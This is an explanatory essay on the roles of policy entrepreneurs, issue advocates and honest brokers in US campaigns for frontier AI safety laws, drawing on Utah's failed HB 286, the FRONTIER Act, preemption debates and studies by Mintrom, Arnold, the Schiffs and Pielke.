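# Policy Entrepreneurs and Issue Advocates in Campaigns for AI Safety Regulation

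## How a proposed rule reaches lawmakers, and the AI rules on offer

AI safety regulation places legal duties on the companies building the most capable general-purpose AI systems, to prevent severe harm such as mass-casualty weapons, large cyberattacks or a system that its operators can no longer control. Since 2023, researchers, advocacy groups, company executives and individual legislators have campaigned for such laws, mostly in the United States. Some press for one rule, such as requiring developers to hold a licence before training a large model. Others present several rules side by side and leave the choice to lawmakers.

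Political scientists named these roles well before campaigns about AI began. A *policy entrepreneur* invests time, reputation or money in getting a policy change adopted. An *issue advocate* is an expert who tries to narrow the choice, often to one preferred option. An *honest broker* is an expert who widens or clarifies the options and leaves the decision to someone else. What any of them can achieve depends on two separate processes, how a problem gets officials' attention and how officials then choose a response.

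### Attention and choice

The *agenda* is the short list of problems that officials are paying serious attention to at a given time. The *alternatives* are the answers they seriously consider to those problems. A problem can be high on the agenda even if every proposed answer to it fails.

American AI policy was in roughly that position at the end of 2026. In an exit poll from the November midterms, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The firm also lists pending proposals, which range from audits to kill switches to an outright ban on superintelligence. A month after the vote, Lau, Frame and colleagues wrote in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that it was still unclear what shape any effort would take.

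The standard account of how attention to problems connects to the choice of policies comes from John Kingdon, a political scientist who studied the US federal government in the 1980s. He described three streams that run largely independently. In the problem stream, events and complaints bring some conditions to officials' notice. In the policy stream, specialists draft and revise proposals, often years before anyone asks for them. In the politics stream, elections, public mood and organised pressure change what officials are willing to do. Major change becomes possible when the three streams meet, during a short period Kingdon called a policy window.

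Suppose residents of a small town have complained for years about a dangerous road junction, and a council engineer has already designed a roundabout for it to ease congestion. Three months before a council election, a car hits a schoolchild there. For a few weeks everyone talks about the junction, and councillors want something to show voters, so the town gets a roundabout. The accident didn't determine that solution, since the town could have chosen traffic lights or a lower speed limit instead. It chose the roundabout because someone had already designed it.

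Having a proposal ready matters because attention can shift before a new one is drafted. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) explain in *Multiple streams analysis* that specialists spend a long time "softening" a proposal, adjusting it until it looks workable, affordable and acceptable to colleagues, the public and elected officials. Most windows of opportunity close before anyone can use them. Cairney and Zahariadis also cite a finding that attention to a problem may last only when officials know a solution already exists, which complicates the idea that problems and policies develop in separate streams. If so, a ready proposal helps to keep its problem on the agenda.

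Kingdon's original framework dealt mainly with how issues reach the agenda and left open why so many of them never lead to policy. Signé (2026), in *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*, reviews attempts to fill that gap. Herweg and colleagues (2015) divided the process into an agenda window, which produces a proposal, and a decision window, in which party numbers and veto powers determine whether the proposal becomes law. Signé also reports a 2024 study by Schiff of social media and Congress, which found that public attention to AI led lawmakers' attention when people discussed its economic side, but not when they discussed its ethics. This single study gives some reason to doubt that public alarm about AI leads to any particular safety rule.

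### What each rule would require

A *policy instrument* is the tool that a law uses. The main instruments on offer apply to *frontier developers*, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer for lawmakers from the Institute for Law & AI, separates tools that act before harm occurs, such as licensing and testing before release, from tools that respond afterwards, such as incident reports. Acting early suits irreversible harm, but regulators must predict the harm and may restrict too much. Acting afterwards lets regulators learn from what actually happened, but it doesn't protect the first victims.

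*Licensing* forbids an activity until a public authority has approved it. A developer would apply before training a large model (or, in milder versions, before releasing one) and show that it meets the authority's safety conditions. A developer that goes ahead without approval breaks the law even if the model never hurts anyone. In one variant that the Institute for Law & AI describes, cloud companies would need government approval before letting a customer begin a training run big enough to produce a frontier model. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), an early and much-cited case for regulating such models, was tentative about licensing. According to the summary from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), the right regime might include licences. The paper also offers another route, a supervisory authority that finds and punishes breaches.

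*Published safety plans and incident reports* leave the developer free to proceed. The company publishes a document, often with parts blacked out, describing how it looks for dangerous capabilities and what it does about them, and updates it, generally at least once a year. It must also report serious incidents to the authorities by a deadline. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine frontier AI regimes by the think tank CSIS, gives the usual deadline under California's S.B. 53 as 15 days, or 24 hours if someone faces imminent death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours, with the same 24-hour exception. Companies that do not comply face civil penalties. Both states enacted these laws in 2025, and CSIS found that these lighter rules, which were close to what companies already did, had passed where heavier ones had failed.

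One objection is that the company sets the standards it is judged by. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues that when companies define safety on their own terms, there are no standards at all.

*Mandatory audits* address part of that complaint. The developer must let an outside examiner check its practices or its models, either on a schedule or before each release. The consequences of a bad result vary widely between proposals. There may be only a critical report, which a regulator can use as grounds for a fine. *The Case for Mandatory Pre-Deployment Safety Audits*, an advocate's proposal, would let the regulator block any release that fails the audit, making the audit much like a licence. Legislators have found even the weaker forms hard to keep in their bills. According to CSIS, drafts of both S.B. 53 and RAISE at some stage required outside evaluation, but the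 final texts ask developers only to disclose whether they used it. Illinois kept the requirement in its S.B. 315.

An *independent verifier* is a private body, approved by government, that checks AI developers against safety standards. It would inspect a developer before release or at intervals, and refuse or withdraw its certificate if the developer failed. Who should then act on the refusal is disputed. Under the plan from Americans for Responsible Innovation, government would examine every covered developer from the start, accredited private verifiers might help later, and only government would impose binding consequences. Independent verification is hard to put into practice because the market for verifiers barely exists. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's critique of one frontier developer's blueprint, argues that with roughly five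 frontier companies to inspect, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a private industry built from scratch.

Under *liability* rules, a developer whose system causes harm may have to compensate the victims if a court finds that the legal conditions are met. The developer does not have to file anything or get permission beforehand. The duty to compensate arises only after the harm, but the prospect of paying gives companies a reason to take care in advance. Two bills that Crowell & Moring describe, the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act, would let victims of hacking sue the developers and operators of the AI agents involved. The outcome of a liability case depends heavily on the standard the court applies. The Institute for Security and Technology sees liability for severe harm as what would give a developer's other obligations consequences, and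 faults the blueprint for stating it as a single principle with no workable test.

A *ban or pause* forbids developers to build or release a specified kind of system, either indefinitely or until some condition is met. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, does both: it would bar the release of superintelligence and halt advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. A careful developer can earn a licence, but no developer can end a pause like this one, because only Congress can meet its condition. Representative Ro Khanna reportedly plans a related proposal that would impose criminal penalties on employees who deploy unauthorised systems.

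Bills can combine several of these tools. The FRONTIER Act, a 2026 House bill, combines incident reports, independent audits and continuing safety assessments with a power for the Secretary of Commerce to suspend a model that presents "an imminent catastrophic risk". In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported on a Senate draft that combines a duty of care (an obligation to take reasonable precautions, which can lead to a lawsuit if breached) with authority to block unsafe models. Calling someone a supporter of such a bill therefore may not show which part of it they wanted.

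### Which developers a rule reaches

A *compute threshold* is the amount of training computation above which a legal duty applies, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations on a computer). People often list it among these instruments, but it differs from them because it only determines who is covered, without specifying what they must do.

A compute threshold can trigger different duties, so a campaigner who asks for "regulation above 10^26" operations has not said what the law should require. California's S.B. 53 uses that threshold to trigger published plans and incident reports, and the FRONTIER Act uses it to trigger audits as well. The Institute for Law & AI notes proposals to require a licence above a compute threshold. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty in which crossing a threshold would bring audits under a network of national AI safety institutes.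 A legislature can also keep the duty and change the trigger. Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues for choosing which companies to cover based more on the company's characteristics than on those of any single model.

### State law, federal law and the votes a bill needs

*Preemption* occurs when federal law displaces state law. A federal *ceiling* bars states from setting rules stricter than the federal one, while a *floor* allows stricter rules and bars only weaker ones.

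Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July with a clause barring states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. In November Trahan published an outline that would change the clause to set minimum federal requirements that states could exceed. Obernolte had not agreed to the change, according to Lau and colleagues.

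Utah's failed HB 286 would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). If Utah had enacted it, the July version of the federal clause would have overridden its central requirements, while the November version would have preserved any provisions more protective than the federal law.

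Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a tech trade group, argues for one national standard, saying that conflicting state rules cost companies money and burden small ones most. His association estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, based on its own assumptions about AI adoption and productivity. The argument about small firms is weaker for frontier rules, which apply to only a few very large companies. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) covers the December 2026 debate, where the privacy advocate Alan Butler called for Congress to match the strongest state protections. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, would have the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines and the states handle matters such as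 fraud and children's safety.

A law can also set a ceiling for a limited time. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered one such House draft in June. Fiefia objected to a three-year freeze, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI". A bare moratorium goes further because it blocks state rules without replacing them with a federal one. The Senate rejected a ten-year version by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025.

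A filibuster or a veto can also stop a federal bill. In a *filibuster*, a minority of senators can hold up most bills indefinitely unless 60 of the 100 vote to end debate. A president can *veto* a bill that Congress has passed, and overriding him takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber (state governors have a similar power). The November 2026 elections brought the Democrats' total in the incoming Senate to 56 seats, four short of the 60 needed to end a filibuster and eleven short of two-thirds of the full Senate. A federal AI law therefore needs Republican votes, whatever kind of rule it contains.

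### Promoting one tool or comparing several

Writers on AI policy approach the same set of possible rules in quite different ways. The advocate of mandatory audits starts with that one rule and adds only the measures needed to make it work. Ho, in *AI Regulation*, considers disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing together and asks whether each is technically and institutionally feasible. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, asks the same questions of five governance proposals, including who should have primary oversight and whether the proposed tools would achieve their purpose.

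Descriptions of policy options sometimes include advice. The Institute for Law & AI primer states that it advocates no specific policy positions, but it later openly recommends that lawmakers, where possible, prefer measures that strengthen society's defences over measures that restrict dangerous capabilities. The primer classifies licensing as a restriction on capabilities, so this recommendation counts against licensing.

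The question for the campaigns of 2023 to 2026 is how an actor's choice to promote one of these tools or compare them affects what lawmakers learn, which rules they adopt, and how far they can trust the expert who brought the proposal.

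## What a policy entrepreneur is and whether one makes a difference

A policy entrepreneur, in Kingdon's sense, may hold elected office, work in a government agency, run an interest group or write reports at a research institute. They share a "willingness to invest their resources" in the hope of a future return, according to Kingdon, whom Michael Mintrom quotes in *So you want to be a policy entrepreneur?* (2019). The resources are time, energy, reputation and sometimes money. The return may be material (such as a better job), purposive (seeing a cause succeed) or solidary (the company and esteem of other people who work for it).

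Mintrom, a political scientist who has studied these actors since the 1990s, adds that policy entrepreneurs must work with others, because nobody changes a law alone, and must promote a *policy innovation*. A policy counts as an innovation if the jurisdiction has never had it, even if it exists elsewhere, or if it goes well beyond the jurisdiction's existing policy. So a company that spends heavily to keep the law as it stands is not a policy entrepreneur in Mintrom's sense, but it could become one by campaigning for a new federal law that overrides state laws.

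### Lobbyists, sponsors and problem brokers

Scholars have not settled whether lobbyists, who are paid to influence officials for a client or an employer, can be policy entrepreneurs, or whether the label belongs only to people who go beyond what their job requires. Kingdon's definition suggests looking at what the person has put at risk. A lobbyist meets it by staking a reputation on a proposal and pressing it for years, rather than stopping when the contract ends, no matter who pays the salary.

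An elected sponsor is the legislator who introduces a bill. Some sponsors do little more than put their names to a text that an outside group wrote. Others draft, negotiate and try again after a defeat, as Scott Wiener did in California when he followed a vetoed AI bill with S.B. 53. Some also confront the industry's opposition personally, as Alex Bores did with New York's RAISE Act. Researchers who work from legislative records sometimes count a lawmaker as a policy entrepreneur for introducing bills on the same subject session after session.

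The Swedish political scientist Åsa Knaggård proposed the term *problem broker* in 2015 for someone who persuades officials that a condition is a public problem without promoting a particular solution. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, published a one-sentence statement, signed by hundreds of researchers and executives, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The signatories were acting as problem brokers because the statement named no law, agency or duty. Several of them campaigned for particular rules at other times, which shows that one person can move between roles.

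### What the work consists of

Campaigners usually begin by defining the problem. They choose which features of a situation to stress, which affects who will support them. Mintrom (2016), in *Achieving Quality Early Childhood Education for All*, gives the example of state lotteries. A lottery meets resistance when the public debate is about morality, but some of that resistance fades when supporters present the same lottery as a way to pay for school repairs without raising taxes. Mintrom also found that campaigners gain popular support when they can argue that there is a crisis and that their proposal would relieve it.

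Someone then has to turn the concern into a proposal that specifies who must do what. Thomas Kalil, who advised Presidents Clinton and Obama and called himself a policy entrepreneur, recommended starting with a clear goal and keeping a large "toolbox" of possible solutions. The proposal also needs evidence. Mintrom describes this work as building a rigorous and defensible body of data to support a given position, and finding new data where gaps weaken it. This is advocacy, even when the data are sound, because the entrepreneur has already picked the position and is not asking which one the evidence favours.

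Building a team brings together people who know different things. When campaigners in Minnesota pushed for school choice, which lets parents pick a school other than the one their district assigns, they combined outsiders who had grassroots ideas with experienced legislators who knew parliamentary procedure in detail. The legislators had not developed the idea themselves, and the outsiders could not move a bill without them.

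The team must also decide where to press its case. Political scientists call the search for the most receptive council, legislature, agency or court *venue shopping*. One example comes from the fight in New York over fracking, which extracts gas by fracturing underground shale. The state imposed a moratorium in 2008 and then spent years writing regulations through a process that outsiders found hard to influence, so campaigners on both sides turned to towns and villages. Two lawyers from Ithaca, Helen and David Slottje, visited more than 80 municipalities to persuade them to restrict drilling through their land-use powers.

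Winning a policy in a small venue can help advocates win it in a larger one. According to Mintrom, politicians fear policies with unknown effects, and a working example nearby provides information and an answer to critics. He points to Wisconsin, whose welfare policies the federal government later adopted in some form. A state AI law can likewise help campaigns elsewhere, which explains why opponents would want to stop a bill even in a state with few AI companies.

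Finally, policy entrepreneurs join the proposal to the problem when a policy window opens. They often have to wait for a window, which commonly opens at the start of a new legislative term or administration. In the meantime, they can gather allies and run trial projects. They can also divide a large change into steps small enough to seem acceptable one at a time, which researchers call salami tactics. Arnold's *Understanding Local Fracking Regulation* found signs of this pattern, under some conditions, in the New York towns with more advocacy.

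### A failed bill in Utah

Doug Fiefia's campaign for HB 286 failed, which makes it a test of whether the definition also fits losing campaigns. Fiefia, a Republican and former sales manager at Google and the software company Workday, entered the Utah House in January 2025. His bill covered developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations and put the heaviest duties on those earning at least $500 million a year. Broadband Breakfast reports that, besides requiring safety plans and incident reports, it would have given whistleblowers a right to sue. Large developers would also have had to publish a child protection plan for any chatbot that had a million monthly users and that minors could foreseeably reach.

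HB 286 cleared a Utah House committee without a dissenting vote. On 12 February 2026 the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs wrote to the Republican majority leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill died in the Senate.

Fiefia sponsored the bill, but his record goes beyond what sponsors ordinarily do and makes him a policy entrepreneur. The innovation was modest, since the compute threshold and the reporting deadline match those in California's S.B. 53, but Utah had no such law. The child protection plan linked a risk that most voters find remote to one that parents already worry about. He had allies outside Utah, including Monique Priestley, a Democrat in the Vermont legislature, with whom he co-chairs a national task force on state AI policy. In June he was among 203 state lawmakers from 42 states who signed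 a letter against the proposed three-year freeze on state AI laws. He also risked his standing in his own party by continuing to argue for state rules against a Republican White House.

Many studies would have missed Fiefia, because a common way to find policy entrepreneurs is to start from a law that passed and ask who was behind it. That method leaves him out but includes a sponsor who did half as much work for a bill that became law. A definition based on the attempt to change policy avoids this problem, but a loose version could cover anyone who ever wrote to a councillor, and researchers have not agreed on how much effort is enough.

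The letter's effect is less certain than the sequence of events suggests. Broadband Breakfast credits the White House with helping to stop the bill, which is plausible because a majority leader has strong reasons to listen to a president of the same party. But many bills fail in the second chamber without any such letter, and an early unanimous committee vote is weak evidence that a bill would have passed. The episode does show a limit on what a policy entrepreneur can do. Fiefia had a problem, a finished draft and allies, but he couldn't create the political conditions the bill needed.

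In June he defeated a sitting state senator, Dan McCay, by 69.5% to 30.5% in the Republican primary, and he will enter the chamber where his bill failed. His win shows that opposing the White House on AI did not end his career, which other Republican legislators may notice. The margin does not prove that Utah Republicans wanted HB 286, since primary voters choose among candidates for many reasons.

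### Whether a funder can be an entrepreneur

Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is a harder case. It is a grant-making organisation funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has funded groups that study or campaign on AI policy, as well as the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places technology specialists as fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks.

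In October 2023 Politico reported that this money was paying the salaries of fellows in offices working on AI legislation. Critics in the article argued that the network was steering lawmakers' attention towards speculative catastrophes and away from harms AI was already causing, such as discrimination. They also worried that the licensing rules popular in these circles would protect leading AI companies, some of which had ties to the funder.

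Horizon says that it takes no side on policy and that its fellows work on the priorities of their host offices. Such arrangements also predate Horizon. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has run congressional fellowships since 1973, because Congress employs few technical specialists. Neither point fully answers the critics. A fellow who receives no instructions still brings a view of which risks matter, and a busy office may rely on that view when it chooses witnesses for a hearing or questions to ask them. But the critics' argument is also incomplete without a case in which an office acted differently because of a fellow.

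When the funder later changed its name, it also set out to manage money for other donors, having mostly advised one couple until then. This makes it harder to treat its grants as one actor's investment in pursuit of a single return.

Mintrom accepts that organisations can be policy entrepreneurs if they consistently and effectively train professional staff who promote policy innovation. Coefficient Giving meets part of this condition, since it has spent money and risked its reputation on AI policy over many years, and the 2023 coverage shows that the reputational risk was real. Whether it promotes an innovation depends on the grant. Funding a campaign to license developers would make it a partner in that campaign. Paying a fellow's salary gives an office more capacity to work on AI, which the office may use to support a strict rule, a weak one or none. If the salary has an effect, it is more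 likely to change which problems the office notices, which is closer to the role of Knaggård's problem broker.

The organisation is therefore best described as a patron of policy entrepreneurs. Proof that it chose grantees or fellows because they supported one particular rule would change that judgement. The distinction also matters for measuring influence. If a funder supports several campaigners for the same policy, a researcher who counts each of them as a separate entrepreneur will overstate how many people arrived at the idea independently.

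### Studies of real laws

Most accounts of policy entrepreneurs are case studies of successful campaigns, which cannot show that the entrepreneur made the difference. Suppose equally determined campaigners push the same bill in all 50 states, and it passes in five. A researcher who studies only the five new laws will find a determined campaigner behind each one and may conclude that campaigners get such laws passed. To learn anything about their effect, the researcher also needs to study the 45 failures and cases where nobody campaigned.

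Mintrom built that comparison in *Policy entrepreneurs and the diffusion of innovation* (1997). He followed school choice through the 48 contiguous states from 1987 to 1992. In a mail survey, he asked members of each state's education policy elite about the people promoting the idea, and their answers identified policy entrepreneurs in 26 states. He then used *event history analysis*, which estimates what raises or lowers the chance that a state that has not yet acted will act in a given year. The method uses the timing of a decision as well as the decision itself, and it keeps the states that never act in the data.

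Mintrom looked separately at whether a legislature considered school choice and whether it approved it. The presence and actions of policy entrepreneurs significantly raised the probability of both, after he controlled for rival explanations. "Significantly" here means that chance alone would rarely produce a link this strong. It does not indicate how much an entrepreneur raises the odds of a law.

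Mintrom and Vergari's later analysis of school choice, *Policy Networks And Innovation Diffusion* (1998), found that entrepreneurs who were more involved in policy networks were more likely to achieve their legislative goals. This fits the emphasis on team building, but it could also mean that networks welcome people who already look likely to win.

Gwen Arnold, a political scientist at the University of California, Davis, studied fracking policy across New York's municipalities. Between 2008 and 2012, 235 of the state's cities, towns and villages passed 358 measures on fracking, including bans, temporary moratoria, zoning changes and resolutions. Nearly 50 of them adopted resolutions in favour of drilling. In *Does Entrepreneurship Work?* (2021), Arnold concluded that policy entrepreneurs had a "consequential, positive impact" on the adoption of policies to ban or restrict fracking, though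 the effect varied between types of entrepreneur. In a talk on the research, she reported that anti-fracking campaigns did better when they had more entrepreneurial traits, above all an understanding of local politics and knowledge of the subject.

*A threat-centered theory of policy entrepreneurship* (Arnold, 2021), a related paper on the same towns and years, shows in more detail how such research identifies entrepreneurs. In 2014, Arnold sent a postal survey to the clerks of 1,539 municipalities, and 31% replied. Each clerk could name the most active person who had tried to get the municipality to oppose fracking, and the most active person on the other side. Clerks in 71 places, about 15% of those that answered, named an opponent of fracking, and 37 named a supporter. Arnold deliberately set the bar low so that people who had tried and failed would count.

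She also sorted the opponents by how much they did. The 38 more engaged ones used 5.5 different strategies on average, and the other 33 used about two, so classifying people only as entrepreneurs or not misses large differences in effort.

### How far to trust these results

Both designs depend on memory. People remember winners better than losers, and five years later a clerk may have forgotten an advocate whose bill failed. If so, the survey will record an entrepreneur more often in places that adopted the policy, and the link between entrepreneurs and laws will look stronger than it is.

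Arnold offers a partial defence by comparing clerks' ratings of each advocate's success with what the municipality had adopted. The two matched fairly well, with correlations of 0.66 for opponents of fracking and 0.72 for supporters (1 would be a perfect match). Clerks were therefore reasonably accurate about the advocates they named, but the comparison doesn't cover any they forgot.

Another difficulty is that entrepreneurs choose where to campaign. If they go where the legislature is already sympathetic, the laws that follow might have passed without them. Arnold's threat paper gives some evidence against the simplest version of this worry. Favourable conditions, such as a liberal electorate or a well-funded local government, generally did not predict where anti-fracking entrepreneurs would appear. Earlier campaigning for fracking predicted it much better. Where that had happened, the chance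 that an opponent would emerge was about 19 percentage points higher in 2009 and 33 points higher in 2010.

She argues that people fear losing more than they value winning, so an active opponent brings them into politics. This removes one source of bias but introduces another. If entrepreneurs appear where a dispute is already heated, the dispute itself may push a council to vote, and the entrepreneur will get credit for a decision that the conflict had made likely. Statistical controls help only as far as they measure how heated the dispute was.

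Other cases show that an entrepreneur is neither necessary nor sufficient for policy change. Attempts to change the degree requirements for nurses failed in three US states where an entrepreneur pushed for the change, and succeeded in a fourth that had none. Several entrepreneurs failed to get a national drought policy adopted in the United States, while Australia adopted one without any. These few cases cannot overturn a study of 48 states, and they are compatible with the weaker claim that an entrepreneur makes change more likely.

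### An experiment with AI policy emails

Random assignment solves the problem of entrepreneurs choosing where to work, because the researcher chooses by lot instead. In late 2021, the political scientists Daniel and Kaylyn Schiff ran a randomized experiment with an AI think tank, emailing more than 7,300 state legislative offices about AI policy (Schiff and Schiff 2023, *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*). Some emails contained a story, some contained expert information, and a control group received only background on the think tank. The emails also presented AI as a matter of either technological competition or ethics.

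The Schiffs then counted who clicked on links to further material and who registered for or attended a webinar. Compared with the control emails, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories raised it by 34%. The Schiffs treat the two as equally effective because the gap is small. These increases are relative, so if 100 in every 1,000 offices had responded to the control email (an invented figure), about 128 would have responded to expert information and 134 to stories. If the starting rate was low, a 34% increase may amount to only a few extra offices.

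The ethical and competitive framings did equally well. LSE's *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024), the Schiffs' account for a general audience, adds that this held regardless of political party. In the 2024 study of social media and Congress, public discussion of AI ethics did not lead lawmakers' attention, but the two results are compatible, because an office may open an email about ethics and still not take up the subject unprompted. Engagement was higher in more professional legislatures and in states with less experience of AI policy.

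This is the strongest evidence here on cause and effect, but the outcome it measures is the furthest from a law. Clicking on a link takes a staff member a few seconds. To become law, a proposal still needs a bill, a committee's approval, votes in two chambers and a governor's signature, and opponents can organise at each stage. When Zelizer (2018) set up an experiment on pending proposals for *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?*, there was little direct evidence even for the assumption that information changes legislators' support for a bill. A single email from a think tank also leaves out most of what entrepreneurs do, including building alliances and negotiating for years.

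The 2021 date also matters, because ChatGPT did not yet exist, most state legislators had never voted on an AI bill, and no party had a settled position. By 2025, Schiff's *How new issues become polarized* was using a survey of 129 state legislators to study whether AI policy, which had looked bipartisan, was becoming partisan. A story that gets a legislator's attention when the subject is new may have less effect once party leaders have told members what to think. HB 286 got attention but still failed. It received a hearing and a unanimous committee vote, then drew attention from the White House that its sponsor did not want.

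None of these studies measures the effect of an entrepreneur on an AI law. A study that did would need to cover every frontier AI bill introduced in state legislatures, including those that failed, and record who was working for each bill before anyone knew whether it would pass. It would also need to include states where nobody campaigned. Utah in 2026 would count as a state with an active entrepreneur and no law.

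## Issue advocates and honest brokers

A policy entrepreneur tries to change the law, and may present one option or several to the officials who decide.

Roger Pielke Jr.'s *The Honest Broker* (2007) gave scientists terms for this difference. As a student, he worked with ozone researchers who complained that policymakers didn't understand science. Later, while working for the US House science committee, he heard the same complaint about scientists, as he recalled in the Free Mind Podcast's *Roger Pielke Jr. Podcast Transcript*.

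### Two questions and four roles

The typology crosses a view of democracy with a view of science. Pielke names one view of democracy after James Madison. On this view, politics is a contest between interest groups, and experts put their knowledge behind a cause like any other participant. He names the alternative after the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider. On that view, the expert's job is to make the options clear to the people in charge.

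In the *linear model* of science, knowledge must come before action, and establishing the facts should sometimes be enough to decide the policy. In the *stakeholder model*, research meant for policy is never free of values, and the people who will use it should have some say in what researchers study.

| | Linear model of science | Stakeholder model of science |
|---|---|---|
| **Madison: groups compete** | Pure scientist | Issue advocate |
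| **Schattschneider: experts clarify choices** | Science arbiter | Honest broker |

Pielke illustrates the roles with a visitor who wants advice on where to eat. Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and technology at Harvard, retells the example in *Speaking Honestly to Power*, her critical review of his book (Jasanoff, 2008). The pure scientist describes a healthy diet. The science arbiter behaves like a hotel concierge and answers whatever the visitor asks. The issue advocate steers the visitor to a favourite restaurant, and the honest broker provides information on all the restaurants.

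Suppose a senator is drafting an AI bill. A pure scientist publishes a paper on how models improve with more computation and leaves her to find it. A science arbiter tells her whether a particular test can detect dangerous biological knowledge in a model. An issue advocate urges her to require a licence. An honest broker explains what a licence, an audit and a liability rule would each do, and what each would miss.

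Real people only approximate these ideal types. Pielke doubts that pure scientists exist at all, because whoever pays for research usually expects it to be useful.

The most helpful role depends on the kind of disagreement. Pielke asks readers to imagine fifty people in an auditorium who hear that a tornado is coming. They all want to survive, so better information about its path will settle whether to go to the basement. If the same fifty people have to decide whether their community should permit abortion, new information will not bring them to agree.

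AI safety involves both empirical questions and questions of values. Experiments can test whether a model can help a novice make a dangerous pathogen, but a science arbiter can't say how much of that risk a country should accept in return for better medical research, because the answer depends on values.

### Open advocacy and stealth advocacy

In *An introduction to The Honest Broker Framework*, Pielke writes, "Issue advocacy is fundamental to a healthy democracy," and calls it the most common role that experts play. He also thinks a political debate can sometimes do without honest brokers. If advocacy groups together cover all the available options, officials can learn what they are by listening to all the groups. Brokers matter more when an issue is stuck in political gridlock or needs highly specialised knowledge, and frontier AI legislation in Congress has had both problems.

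He objects to *stealth issue advocacy*, which presents advocacy for a policy as if it were only a report of the science. His standard example is the slogan "follow the science." He also cites the common claim that, according to the UN's climate panel, the world must halve its emissions by 2030. The cut is necessary if the world wants a given chance of limiting warming to 1.5 degrees, a target governments chose through negotiation, but the claim leaves out that condition.

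The same thing could happen with AI if, for example, a researcher testified that "the science shows" that any model trained with more than 10^26 operations needs a licence. Experiments might show that models above that threshold are more likely to have some dangerous ability, but they cannot show that a licence is a better response than an audit, or that the extra safety is worth the delay. If the researcher instead described the experiments, said that she found the risk too high and called for a licence requirement for that reason, she would be an open advocate. Pielke called a climate version of that statement "perfectly fine" when the Free Mind Podcast interviewer put it to him.

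Experts who advocate openly can lose trust, however. Pielke compares the outspoken expert to a doctor who greets a patient by saying that he loves a certain drug and prescribes it to everyone. The patient knows where the doctor stands and may trust him less for it. Similarly, an expert who campaigns openly for licensing can be entirely honest and still lose the confidence of legislators who dislike licensing.

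Jasanoff reads Pielke's book as a plea for more brokers and fewer advocates. Its publisher describes it as offering scientists a range of options without prescribing one. Both descriptions are partly right. Pielke says he doesn't care which role his students choose, but he advises them against stealth advocacy.

### Where entrepreneurs fit

The terms *entrepreneur* and *advocate* describe different things, so one person can be both, only one or neither. Pielke wrote about experts, but the table also includes politicians and governments because they too narrow or widen choices.

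| | Narrows the choice | Widens or clarifies the choice |
|---|---|---|
| **Invests in getting a change adopted** | Doug Fiefia, campaigning for HB 286 in Utah | The British government, helping to set up an international scientific report on AI safety |
| **Does not** | The White House office that wrote to the Utah Senate against HB 286 | The Institute for Law & AI, publishing a primer for lawmakers |

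Fiefia chose a measure and pressed for it, as most people expect a policy entrepreneur to do. The White House also tried to narrow the choice by removing an option, but its letter proposed no new policy for Utah.

In November 2023 Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where the governments present agreed to support a shared scientific assessment of advanced AI. Britain's AI Security Institute now supplies much of the staff that coordinates the assessment. The innovation was a new source of advice that leaves each government free to choose its own rules. Few campaigners belong in this part of the table, because people willing to spend years on a cause have usually already settled on a rule. Most of the exceptions campaign for a better way of choosing rules.

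Counting the Institute for Law & AI among the honest brokers, who widen the range of policy options, relies on its own statement that it advocates no specific position. That statement needs checking, as does anyone's claim to be only setting out the options.

### Three attempts to set out the options

The primer from the Institute for Law & AI is unusually broad. State lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, and the primer is meant to help legislators tell these bills apart. It sorts the harms into six categories and the possible targets of a law into seven groups, from chip manufacturers to the people who use AI products. For each group, it lists examples of rules and the advantages and disadvantages of targeting it.

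The discussion of model developers is an example. Disclosure rules are among the least controversial, but they can expose trade secrets and may conflict with the constitutional protection against compelled speech. Required tests can catch a flaw before it spreads to hundreds of applications, though developers may tune their models to pass. Liability does not fully compensate victims when the damage exceeds what the company can pay. A legislator who already favours one of these rules will also learn its weaknesses, which an advocate has little reason to mention.

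The primer takes sides in places. It states a preference for measures that strengthen society's defences, and it calls companies that build AI into products "one of the most promising regulatory targets". Neither is stealth advocacy, because readers can see the recommendation and the reasons for it.

The choice of subject matter is easier to overlook. The six categories leave out environmental harm and the use of copyrighted work in training. The stated reason is that the paper covers harm from using AI, not from making it. Still, a legislator whose constituents are angry about a new data center will find little help with that complaint, and data centers helped put AI on voters' minds in November 2026.

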